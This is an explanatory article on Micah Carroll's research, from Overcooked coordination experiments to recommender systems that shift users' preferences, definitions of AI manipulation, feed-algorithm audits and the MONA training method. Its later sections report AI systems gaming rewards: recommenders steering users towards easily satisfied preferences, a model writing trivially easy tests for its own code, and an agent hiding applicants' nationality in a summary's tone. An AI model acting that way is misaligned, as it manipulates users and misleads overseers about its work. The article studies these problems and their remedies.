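# Micah Carroll's research on AI manipulation and changing human preferences

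## Micah Carroll and the Overcooked experiments on cooperation with people

Micah Carroll is an AI safety researcher who studies how AI systems affect the people whose behaviour and judgements they learn from. According to *Micah Carroll*, a profile by the science outreach organisation Wonderfest, he completed a statistics degree at UC Berkeley in 2019 and was a research intern at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) before he began a PhD at the university under Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell. He is now on leave from the PhD and works at OpenAI. MATS's list of research fellowship mentors, *OpenAI Safety Team*, gives his post as Member of Technical Staff in Safety Oversight Research and his interests as AI deception, monitorability and scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people struggle to check. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating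 Deployment*, a 2026 paper Carroll co-wrote with Williams, Sheahan and others, forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by giving it the openings of real past conversations and having it write the next reply.

Machine learning usually treats people as a fixed source of data, and systems learn from their clicks, ratings and demonstrations. Carroll studies what happens when a system's own actions change how people behave, what they want or how they rate. On his academic homepage, he says he is interested in changes of preference, value and belief, and in how contact with AI systems may affect them. He also guesses there that he is best known for his work with a cooking game. That work came first and addressed a simpler question, whether an AI that has practised only with other AIs can work with a person at all.

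### The kitchen as a decision problem

For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial video game in which players run a kitchen together. Two chefs move around a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step a chef can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it.

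Mathematically this is a Markov decision process, the standard description of acting over time. It has a set of states (where the chefs stand, what they hold, what is in each pot), a set of actions for each player, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores outcomes with a number. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the actions, and not on how the chefs got there. A policy, written π, is the rule by which a player chooses its next action from what it has observed. If the AI follows π_A and its partner follows π_P, the team's expected score is

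J(π_A, π_P) = E[R(s₁) + R(s₂) + … + R(s_h)]

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the successive states and h is the horizon, the number of steps over which the reward adds up. In most of the 2019 experiments h was 400. With a horizon of one, fetching an onion is worthless, because no points arrive on that step. With a horizon of 400 it is the start of a soup.

Reinforcement learning (RL) looks for a policy with a high J by trial and error, making actions that lead to higher reward more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, the reward comes from people's judgements of the output. In the kitchen, this would mean that the partner graded the AI chef after every round and the grades replaced the soup points. The 2019 study instead used soup as the reward, and the person was only the partner, π_P. Training takes millions of steps, more than any volunteer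 will play, so a human model has to stand in for the person. This is a program that predicts or imitates what a person would do.

### Why a partner's mistakes are expensive

By 2019, self-play, in which an AI trains against copies of itself, had produced systems that did well against expert humans in several competitive games. Carroll and colleagues used two small game trees to explain why playing against real people did not hurt these systems' performance.

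In the competitive tree, the AI moves left or right, then the human moves, trying to keep the AI's payoff low. An AI that plans for a perfect opponent goes right, because it is sure of getting at least 3 there and could get less on the left. If the human then makes a mistake, the AI gets 7. In the cooperative tree, both players want a high payoff. The best outcome, 8, is on the left, so the AI goes left and relies on the human to choose the right branch. The human chooses the wrong one, and both get 1, the worst payoff in the tree. Planning for a perfect opponent guarantees the AI a minimum payoff in a competitive game, and a wrong guess about the opponent can only raise its score, but an AI that plans for a perfect partner in a cooperative game has no such guarantee.

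Agents that train together can also settle on private conventions. The paper cites AI players of the card game Hanabi that came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a meaning no human partner would guess.

### The 2019 experiment

The team designed five kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that the chefs keep bumping into each other. Asymmetric Advantages puts each chef closer to a different part of the job. In Coordination Ring, the chefs must get around a loop without blocking each other, and in Forced Coordination, neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them around it, but this strategy is easy to miss.

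Pairs of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then played each kitchen. The researchers threw out games that scored below roughly what one person could achieve alone, which left 12 to 17 per kitchen, about 16 on average. They split these games into two halves and fitted an imitation model to each by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of which action the person took in which situation. One model served as the training partner, and the other, the "proxy human", stood in for a real person at test time. Both models were crude and sometimes got stuck, so the team made them act at random after three steps in the same spot.

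Three kinds of agent used no human data. The first was trained by self-play. The second came from population-based training, in which several agents (here three) train with each other and an altered copy of the best replaces the worst. The third was a planner that worked out the best joint plan for both chefs and recomputed it after every step. The team compared these with an RL agent that practised with the imitation model (called the human-aware agent below), a planner that used the same model, and the imitation model itself as a player. On most layouts, agents that trained with a competent human model from the first step tended to let it do all the cooking, so the human-aware agent began training in self-play and the team gradually introduced the model.

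The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with copies of themselves. They struggled to match even plain imitation with the proxy human, and the human-aware agent beat them. The proxy's clumsiness explains only part of the drop, because an RL agent trained with the proxy itself, the study's "gold standard", scored far higher with it. Planning was feasible on only two layouts. A planner with an exact model of its partner did well there, but one that planned with the training model got caught in loops when paired with the proxy and often scored almost nothing.

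In the test with real people, 60 participants each played all five layouts with a single type of agent. The human-aware agent did better than the alternatives in three layouts and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. An analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would produce, gave F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01. In pairwise comparisons, the human-aware agent outperformed the agents trained by self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01).

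That result is more fragile than it looks. The team had removed 41 games by hand, some because they were broken off or idle, and many others because the participant was toying with the agent instead of cooking. When the uncooperative games were put back, the direction of the effect did not change and the lead over population-based training remained significant, but the lead over self-play did not (p = .06). The overall test fell to F(2,250) = 4.10, for which the paper again gives p < .01, though the correct value is about .018. The researchers disclosed the exclusions and the reanalysis in an appendix.

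The human-aware agent's advantage was smaller with people than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues guess that this was because people adapted. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same route to the serving area, even with someone standing in the way. Real participants learned this and moved, which the proxy human could never learn to do. That kind of learning helps a rigid agent much more than a flexible one. The quality of the human model also mattered. The human-aware agent had no advantage in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the imitation model was poor.

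### Human data, or only variety?

The paper considers another explanation for its results. An imitation model behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so a learner that trains with it encounters a wider range of situations. That variety might account for the whole benefit, regardless of whether the model resembles a person. The researchers thought this unlikely for two reasons. Population-based training should also widen a learner's experience, but it had failed in the same way as self-play. The planners could handle any state and still did badly with a human partner.

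The population argument is weak because three agents that train together need not differ much. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) point out that co-training in a cooperative game pushes agents towards playing alike. In their alternative, Fictitious Co-Play, they trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that each could develop its own habits, and saved untrained, half-trained and expert versions of each. They then froze these versions and trained a new agent to score as well as possible with all of them. Including the untrained and half-trained versions improved the results considerably. With a human proxy as partner, the new agent averaged 10.6 soups per game when trained with the full pool and 4.7 when trained with experts only. With partners that acted at random, it averaged 8.6 and 1.0.

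Strouse and colleagues then ran a study with 114 people. Fictitious Co-Play outscored their version of the 2019 human-aware method, and participants preferred it as a partner. The comparison put the 2019 method at a slight disadvantage, because their imitation models used five human games per layout, while Carroll's team had about 16. Even so, after this study it is hard to argue that an agent needs human data to cooperate with people in this game. The human-aware agent again beat self-play, as it had in 2019.

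Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, went at the rival explanation directly. They trained ten self-play agents separately and paired them with one another. Then they repeated the training with one change: games could start from situations that had come up when the mismatched agents played together. No agent ever trained with a different partner, so the agents had no chance to agree on conventions. They only saw more of the kitchen. These are the average scores:

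| Layout | With a copy of itself | With a separately trained agent | With a separately trained agent, after the wider starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Most of the failure disappears, which strongly supports the rival explanation for agents paired with other agents, but does not settle how agents work with people. Separately trained agents cooperate almost perfectly in Cramped Room, yet in that layout the 2019 self-play agents did worse than the human-aware one when paired with real participants. Gessler and colleagues noticed a similar problem when they themselves played with the 2019 agents. Leaving plates on several counters was enough to stall all of them, including the human-aware agent. Variety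 therefore helps when it covers the situations that people create, and a human model is one imperfect way to identify them.

Carroll and colleagues had also proposed an experiment that could prove them wrong, which was to train one agent on arbitrary layouts and see whether self-play becomes good enough. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran essentially this experiment in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They trained a self-play agent on kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable layouts, holding out the original five. The agent then played two of the held-out layouts with 80 people. It scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play, which had trained on those two layouts. It scored lower than E3T, a specialist method that had also trained on them, but participants rated the self-play agent the better partner, and it bumped into them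 least often. These results support the 2019 guess that wide enough experience would make self-play viable.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that agents trained on varied layouts but without varied partners still form private habits. In a simple foraging task with new partners and new goal locations, such an agent scored about half as much as one trained with both kinds of variety. The combined method also had the best scores in Overcooked with 73 human participants. It was trained without human data, though the researchers used the 2019 recordings to build simulated people for one of their tests.

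Other work has tried to make better use of limited human data. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) sought human models that generalise from fewer examples by building in an expectation of near-optimal play. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) pre-trains a model of possible partners on simulated agents, then adjusts it with human games. There is good reason to keep using some human data, because no amount of practice with partners who only pursue points would reveal that someone wants something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, which is slower on that layout. A Fictitious Co-Play agent, which has trained only with partners who pursue points, spoils the player's plan.

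### The benchmark now

Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, meaning cooperation with a partner the agent has never met. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) adds a third chef to the game. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) use Overcooked to test an agent that adjusts to a new partner from a record of their recent games, without retraining. *DuoCook* (2026) borrows the game's idea to test visual planning.

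Gessler and colleagues think the original Overcooked is no longer suitable for measuring zero-shot coordination, because both players can see everything and so never need to communicate. Their replacement hides the recipe from one of the chefs. On one of its simpler layouts, self-play agents average 154 points with themselves and minus 55 with unfamiliar partners, since serving a wrong dish now loses points. Fictitious Co-Play scores 46 with unfamiliar partners on that layout, the best of the four methods tested, but none of the four solves the new layouts. The original layouts are still widely used. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports results on them with both human proxies and real players, and *NestRL* (2026), which studies how people and AI adapt to each other, calls the game a standard benchmark.

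The 2019 design left out mutual adaptation, and Carroll and colleagues listed "humans who learn" among its limits. Their human model was a fixed rule from situations to actions, and nothing the AI did could alter that rule. An agent that trains against such a model cannot discover that its own behaviour teaches the partner anything. The participants in Cramped Room did learn, and they made way for an agent that would not change its route, which probably raised its score. If the training partner had also been able to learn, RL would have rewarded any policy that changed the partner's behaviour in ways that raised the score. The same would apply if the policy changed a person's preferences rather than their movements.

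## Recommender systems that change what users want

A recommender system picks the posts, videos or products that appear in a person's feed, and it learns what to pick from earlier clicks. Companies traditionally built these systems to satisfy whatever users wanted at that moment. More recently, YouTube, Meta and others have worked on using RL to raise engagement over longer periods. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argued that this creates an incentive to change what users want. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because more content exists for them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. A system whose reward adds up over many steps can score higher by first moving a user towards such preferences and then serving them. This can happen without any engineer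 planning it, because the standard objective counts engagement and assigns no value, good or bad, to a change in the user's preferences.

The researchers proposed that a company estimate these shifts before deploying a recommender, judge whether they are acceptable, and if necessary train the system to avoid them.

### Forecasting a shift

Their model represents a user's preferences at time t as a vector u_t and the item the user picks as a vector x_t. The engagement value is the dot product u_t · x_t. In the experiments, both vectors lie on a circle of radius one, so engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the item points the same way as the user's preferences, 0 if they are at a right angle, and −1 if the item points the opposite way. At each step, the recommender shows a "slate" of items, the user picks one, and the user's preferences may then change.

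A platform never sees u_t, only slates and choices. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on logs of past interactions. It takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. A fixed formula, the choice model, turns that distribution into a prediction of the next pick:

P(user picks x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β u_t · x)

A higher β means that users pick their favourites more consistently. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices people made, so it has to learn how preferences change without any labelled examples of them. To test a recommender before it is deployed, the researchers have it produce a slate, draw a simulated choice from the network's prediction, add both to the history and repeat. Many runs of this simulation show how a whole population's preferences would probably change.

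The method's weak point is that it assumes the choice model is known. Different preferences can lead to the same choices, so researchers could not distinguish them from the data without some assumption of this kind. When the team gave the network a somewhat wrong choice model, its estimates stayed fairly close to those of an ideal calculation using the true dynamics. The wrong model also predicted choices less accurately, which a company could notice and use to correct the model.

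### Safe shifts and the penalised objective

Carroll's team did not try to define a good preference change. They named some changes that they considered fairly safe and measured how far a recommender departs from them. If x_t is what the user picks under recommender π, the distance is

D(u^π, u^safe) = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t^π − x_t · u_t^safe]

The formula compares how much the user enjoys the items now with how much the same user would have enjoyed them after a safe shift in preferences.

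The researchers used two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, u₀, under which any change is suspect. They call this baseline "very crude", since people change their minds all the time for good reasons. The second is the "natural" shift, which would ideally be how someone's preferences develop when they can see all content and no system chooses for them. Nobody can collect such data, so the researchers substituted the preferences a user would develop under a recommender that shows random content, u_t^rnd.

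Penalised training subtracts both distances from total engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂. Multiplying this out leaves (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) times the engagement term, plus ν₁ and ν₂ times the baseline terms. After dividing by the first coefficient, the objective at each step is

E[x_t · u_t^π + ν₁′ x_t · u₀ + ν₂′ x_t · u_t^rnd]

In the experiments, all three terms have equal weight (ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3). The recommender then scores best with items that suit the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have after a random feed.

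### The simulation

Testing this requires knowing people's true preferences, so the researchers simulated the users too. They generated 10,000 interaction histories of ten steps each, using 7,500 to train the network and 2,500 to check it. The simulated users start with preferences around 130° on the circle. They expect future feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one, and their preferences tend to drift towards ones that would make them enjoy those feeds more. This rule for how preferences change comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose what to like.

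The team also built in two regions that attract users, at 80° and 270°. Users near these points choose more consistently (β is 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°), so a recommender can get more engagement from them, especially at 270°. Under a random feed, preferences spread out and drift mostly towards 80°. The unpenalised RL recommender instead concentrated users around 270°. A myopic recommender, which looks only one step ahead, pushed them the same way but less strongly. A user who started at 130° would originally have valued an item at 270° at cos 140°, or about −0.77, so a user moved from there to 270° now likes items they would once have rejected.

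The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated users and computed with the users' true preferences. The last two recommenders trained only on the learned user model, not on the simulated users themselves.

| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, initial preferences | Same items, natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
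| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| RL, learned model only | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| RL, penalised, learned model only | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

(The sums are the published ones and differ from the columns by up to 0.03.)

The RL recommender gets the most engagement and does worst on both baselines. The penalty reverses this, and it works almost as well when the recommender has trained only on the learned model. This matters in practice because no responsible company would train an unsafe recommender on its customers.

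### How much the simulation proves

The penalty reduces engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few businesses that depend on advertising would agree. Compared with the myopic recommender, the loss is only about 8%, and this is the fairer comparison for a company that has not yet adopted long-horizon RL.

The headline comparison is also partly circular, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise the same sum of three metrics that the researchers treat as their best proxy for "true value". A high score shows that the optimisation worked, but not that users are better off. To show that, the study would need a measure that played no part in training, such as users' own judgement of how they had changed.

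A more worrying flaw appeared when the team used the learned model to evaluate recommenders as well as to train them. It gave the unpenalised RL system from the fifth row a sum of 7.17, more than twice the true 3.36, and put its score under natural preferences at +1.48, when the true figure was −1.83. A company relying on this audit would have missed that the recommender was pushing people's preferences away from where they would otherwise have gone. The researchers emphasise that the model preserves the ranking of policies, and it does separate penalised from unpenalised systems by a wide margin. However, it swaps the order of the two penalised systems, whose true scores are close. The method is therefore more useful for comparing two candidate recommenders than for certifying that one is safe.

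These errors arose under favourable conditions. All the training histories came from random or nearly random feeds, which made the random baseline easy to learn, whereas a real platform's logs come mostly from systems that already optimise for engagement. The simulated users also had to pick something from every slate and could not close the app. Above all, the researchers chose an environment in which an RL system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they acknowledge that not every real setting will have this property. The simulation shows that ordinary training can produce such behaviour when it increases reward, but not how often it would increase reward on real platforms.

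The random feed is a questionable proxy for how preferences would develop naturally. In the simulation, it moves people from 130° towards a region where they are easier to please. Carroll raised a version of this problem a year later, with different co-authors. People left to themselves might become more polarised, and "no recommender" could mean random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Each option gives a different baseline, and choosing between them is a value judgement.

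### When influence becomes manipulation

The 2022 study freely uses the word "manipulate" to describe how recommenders can affect users. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked what that word should mean when no human designer intends the manipulation, and described four axes for characterizing it.

**Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if changing their behaviour, beliefs or preferences would raise its reward in training. It may never act on that incentive, for example because it has too little data or capacity.

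A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. This is a claim about patterns of behaviour, not about a mind. One possible test is to change the situation and see whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence.

**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking them is an unreliable measure because they may be wrong about how the system works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

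One way to assess harm is to ask whether the person would have been better off without the system's action. This brings back the problem of the baseline.

The researchers did not combine these axes into a single definition, because each one raises problems. If intent were not required, a harmful action that a system takes once by chance while exploring would count as manipulation. If all intentional influence counted, so would a tutoring program that orders maths exercises to improve students' understanding, even though changing students is its whole purpose.

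On these axes, the simulation clearly has only an incentive, which is built in. The RL recommender's steady push towards 270° could count as intent in this behavioural sense. Covertness does not apply, because the simulated users have no awareness to bypass, and whether the influence is harmful depends entirely on the two baselines. "Influence under an incentive" would be a more accurate description than "manipulation".

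Carroll and colleagues think influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. If people know about the influence, it is persuasion when they meaningfully agree to it and coercion when they don't. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects this kind of view with cases of open manipulation. In one, a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear", and she feels guilty and cancels. In another, someone openly tempts a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic to drink, so that she will lose a promotion. The influence is open in both cases, but it isn't coercion, because both targets could still have refused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) also includes guilt among the tactics it lists at the start. Klenk argues instead that manipulation is careless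 influence, whether hidden or not.

The objection defeats covertness as a strict requirement for manipulation. If manipulation had to be hidden, a platform's conduct would stop counting as manipulation once the platform explained its algorithm. Many people already know that their feed favours posts that make them angry, and they keep scrolling. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) argue that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation, but that regulators need to allow for cases like the guilt trip. They also wanted the Act, then in draft, to cover the distortion of preferences as well as behaviour, because a system could change what people want now and affect what they do much later.

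### Evidence from real feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited a working recommender, Twitter's algorithm, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants, who had not yet seen the algorithm's selection in their feed, then rated all of the tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets separates the algorithm's effect from users' own decisions about whom to follow.

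The algorithm's tweets were more partisan than those in the chronological feed and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations (SD). Its political tweets also expressed more anger (0.75 SD). Readers said the algorithm's selection left them feeling worse about their political opponents (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD). They liked it a little more overall (0.06 SD) but wanted its political tweets less (−0.18 SD). Twitter's internal experiments had found that the same algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform, so higher engagement did not mean higher stated satisfaction, at least for politics.

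One remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking each user's ten best-rated tweets from the roughly twenty collected. These tweets were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because the selection removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level.

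The audit measured content, immediate reactions and stated satisfaction at a single point in time. The researchers acknowledge that it did not measure lasting changes in preference. It also did not test the 2022 argument about long horizons, because Twitter's algorithm was closer to the myopic recommender. The algorithm scored each tweet by predicting ten kinds of engagement with it, such as replying or lingering for two minutes.

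A later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap with a broader measure. It compared the personal values of 715 US users with the values expressed in their feeds on X (formerly Twitter). Posts from accounts they followed matched their values moderately well (an average rank correlation of 0.30). The values the algorithm amplified correlated negatively with their own (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. A possible cause is that people reply to posts they object to, and X has weighted predicted replies up to 27 times as heavily as likes. Epstein and colleagues have not yet tested that explanation causally.

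Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did measure attitudes in two field experiments, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week in the summer of 2024, after three days of observation. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. Moving these posts down made people feel 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and adding more of them made people 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the trend in affective polarization in the United States. The final survey took place a day after the experiment ended, so it cannot show whether the effect lasted.

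Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. This is encouraging given the 30% loss in the simulation, though their intervention was much narrower than the 2022 penalty. Most of their estimates also suggested a small drop in engagement, which a larger study might detect.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), is the closest test of preference change under a platform's own algorithm. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 US users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on for people who had previously used the chronological feed raised their engagement by 0.14 SD and moved a combined index of their political attitudes 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, it made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues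 such as inflation, immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off for people who had previously used it had no comparable effect. Party identification and hostility between the parties did not change in either group.

The effect after seven weeks is modest, but it is a measured change in what people want from politics, caused by a commercial recommender. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and posts with far more likes and comments, and the shift in attitudes may be a by-product of that selection. The result does not show that the algorithm moved people *because* conservative users are easier to engage, as the 2022 argument would require.

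The asymmetry probably arose because people on the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them. People who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey missed. But Gauthier and colleagues checked what the newly exposed users would see if they switched back, and found that their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had never switched. This is a serious problem for any "natural" baseline on a real platform, because a chronological feed meant to show how people develop without the algorithm already reflects the accounts the algorithm led them to follow.

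## Whose preferences should an AI serve if it can change them?

The 2022 penalty required someone to decide which preferences a recommender should respect: the ones a user starts with, the ones they would have developed anyway, or the ones they have now. Carroll, Foote and colleagues studied that decision in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They set measurement aside by assuming that the designer knows everything a person might come to want and how each action would change it. Even then, they found no satisfactory general rule for what the AI should maximise.

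### A model in which the judge can change

Their model is the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP). It has the states and actions of an ordinary Markov decision process, plus a set Θ of "cognitive states". A cognitive state θ covers anything in the person that affects how they judge the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition function gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together:

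T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

An action can therefore change both the world and the person who evaluates it.

The team's main example is a man called Bob. At each step, an AI either shows him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. These are his rewards:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
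|---|---|---|
| Judged by natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Judged by Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Each row applies to every step, whatever state Bob is in. Natural Bob objects even to content he would enjoy after becoming a conspiracy theorist, so the best policy by his standards never shows it. The best policy by the conspiracy theorist's standards always shows it. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous when no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, as in this example.

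Carroll and colleagues measure influence against the inaction policy, which always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of how their preferences, θ, develop compared with inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the person. The definition deliberately includes side effects, so an AI can have an influence incentive without aiming to change anyone's preferences.

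Making θ part of the state, with a single reward function that takes it as an input, does not remove the ambiguity. When the AI first shows Bob the content, he is in his natural state before the step and a conspiracy theorist after it. The function must assign one number to that step, but the table lists both −100 and +100. The usual convention is to use the θ from before the step, which already decides who should judge. The researchers also prove that any DR-MDP can be converted into an ordinary Markov decision process if the state stores the whole history, but the designer must choose an objective first, and the proof does not help with that choice.

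### Judging each moment by the person at that moment

One natural choice is real-time reward, where the person's current cognitive state judges each step:

U_RT = Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

An RL recommender trained on engagement does roughly this, because each click comes from the user as they are when they click.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state. The first act of influence scores −100, and each later one scores +100 because Bob is by then judging it as a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing scores +10 per step. After one step, influence totals −100 and doing nothing totals 10. After two steps, the totals are 0 and 20. After three, influence is ahead by 100 to 30, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step. For any horizon of three or more steps, the best policy under real-time reward therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one.

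A defender of this objective could reply that if the scores are right, Bob is better off. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes the scores of different versions of a person can be added on a common scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. Natural Bob could also exaggerate his objection to outweigh the later gains, and conspiracy-theorist Bob could exaggerate in return, and so on indefinitely.

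Their second example is a more persuasive answer. In a person's original state, inaction is worth 5 and influence 0. In the influenced state, inaction is worth 25 and influence 20. The person prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. The real-time objective overrides that preference and favours influence at every step except the last, because both actions score 20 points more in the influenced state.

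### Judging everything by the original person

If later preferences are suspect, the AI could maximise reward as judged by the person's initial preferences. This protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy keeps him one, and influences him again if he returns to his natural state by chance. The researchers call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It would encourage those patterns even if the user would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining on new feedback may not help, because a locked-in person may ask for more of the same.

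The initial-reward objective can also lead an AI to push people away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it, and his real-time reward is −10 per step. The objective still uses his initial preferences, which favor poetry, so the best policy is to keep encouraging him. Some people would accept being unhappy for the sake of their art, but Derek no longer does once he is a poet, and the objective gives his new view no weight.

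### Why changing the horizon is not enough

Bob's case depends on the horizon, and Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for real-time reward. Their Theorem 1 covers cases with two cognitive states and no randomness, in which one action moves the person permanently from one state to the other. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, then every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough. Any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the gain recurs at every later step, so over enough steps the gain outweighs even a very large loss. Bob falls just outside the theorem because he recovers when the AI stops, but the same reasoning applies to him.

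Keeping horizons short, as this suggests, can backfire with clickbait, which gets more clicks now but lowers later reward by leaving users disillusioned with the recommendations. A recommender with a horizon of one chooses clickbait. One with a longer horizon accounts for the loss of trust, so ordinary news scores better until the final step, when there is no later reward to lose. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

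Lengthening the horizon can remove clickbait but also make it worthwhile to foster an addictive habit. The incentive to influence people doesn't necessarily keep rising or keep falling as the horizon grows. In one constructed example, influence first becomes possible at a horizon of two, is worthwhile from six to fifteen, and stops being worthwhile at sixteen.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by how long it predicted the user would keep watching in that session. That prediction depends on what the system will recommend next, even though the method looks myopic. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly deploying and retraining such a predictor amounts to long-horizon reinforcement learning if its estimates are accurate enough.

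### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, describes an agent that maximises only its immediate reward plus an approval score at each step. The score is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will prove later. The overseer bases it on whether the plan looks good, without waiting to see how it turns out.

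Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary RL agent has an incentive to control all of them. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed those tests. Ordinary RL taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests. With MONA it did not learn to do this, and its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. The approval used in MONA has to be independent of outcomes. When Farquhar's team based approval on simulated continuations instead of a forecast in a loan-approval task, the agent learned to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary.

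MONA could in principle deal with clickbait, because an overseer who expects users to lose trust would withhold approval. But it does not remove influence incentives as Carroll and colleagues define them. Their definition includes influence that is only a side effect, while the MONA theorem covers only influence that benefits the agent. A one-step clickbait recommender gains nothing from disillusioning a user, but its best policy still does so. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to sway whoever gives the approval, and that MONA cannot prevent misconduct that fits into one step, such as flattering a user. Approval could also fail as a safeguard if Bob himself gives it, because he may stop objecting once he has become a conspiracy theorist.

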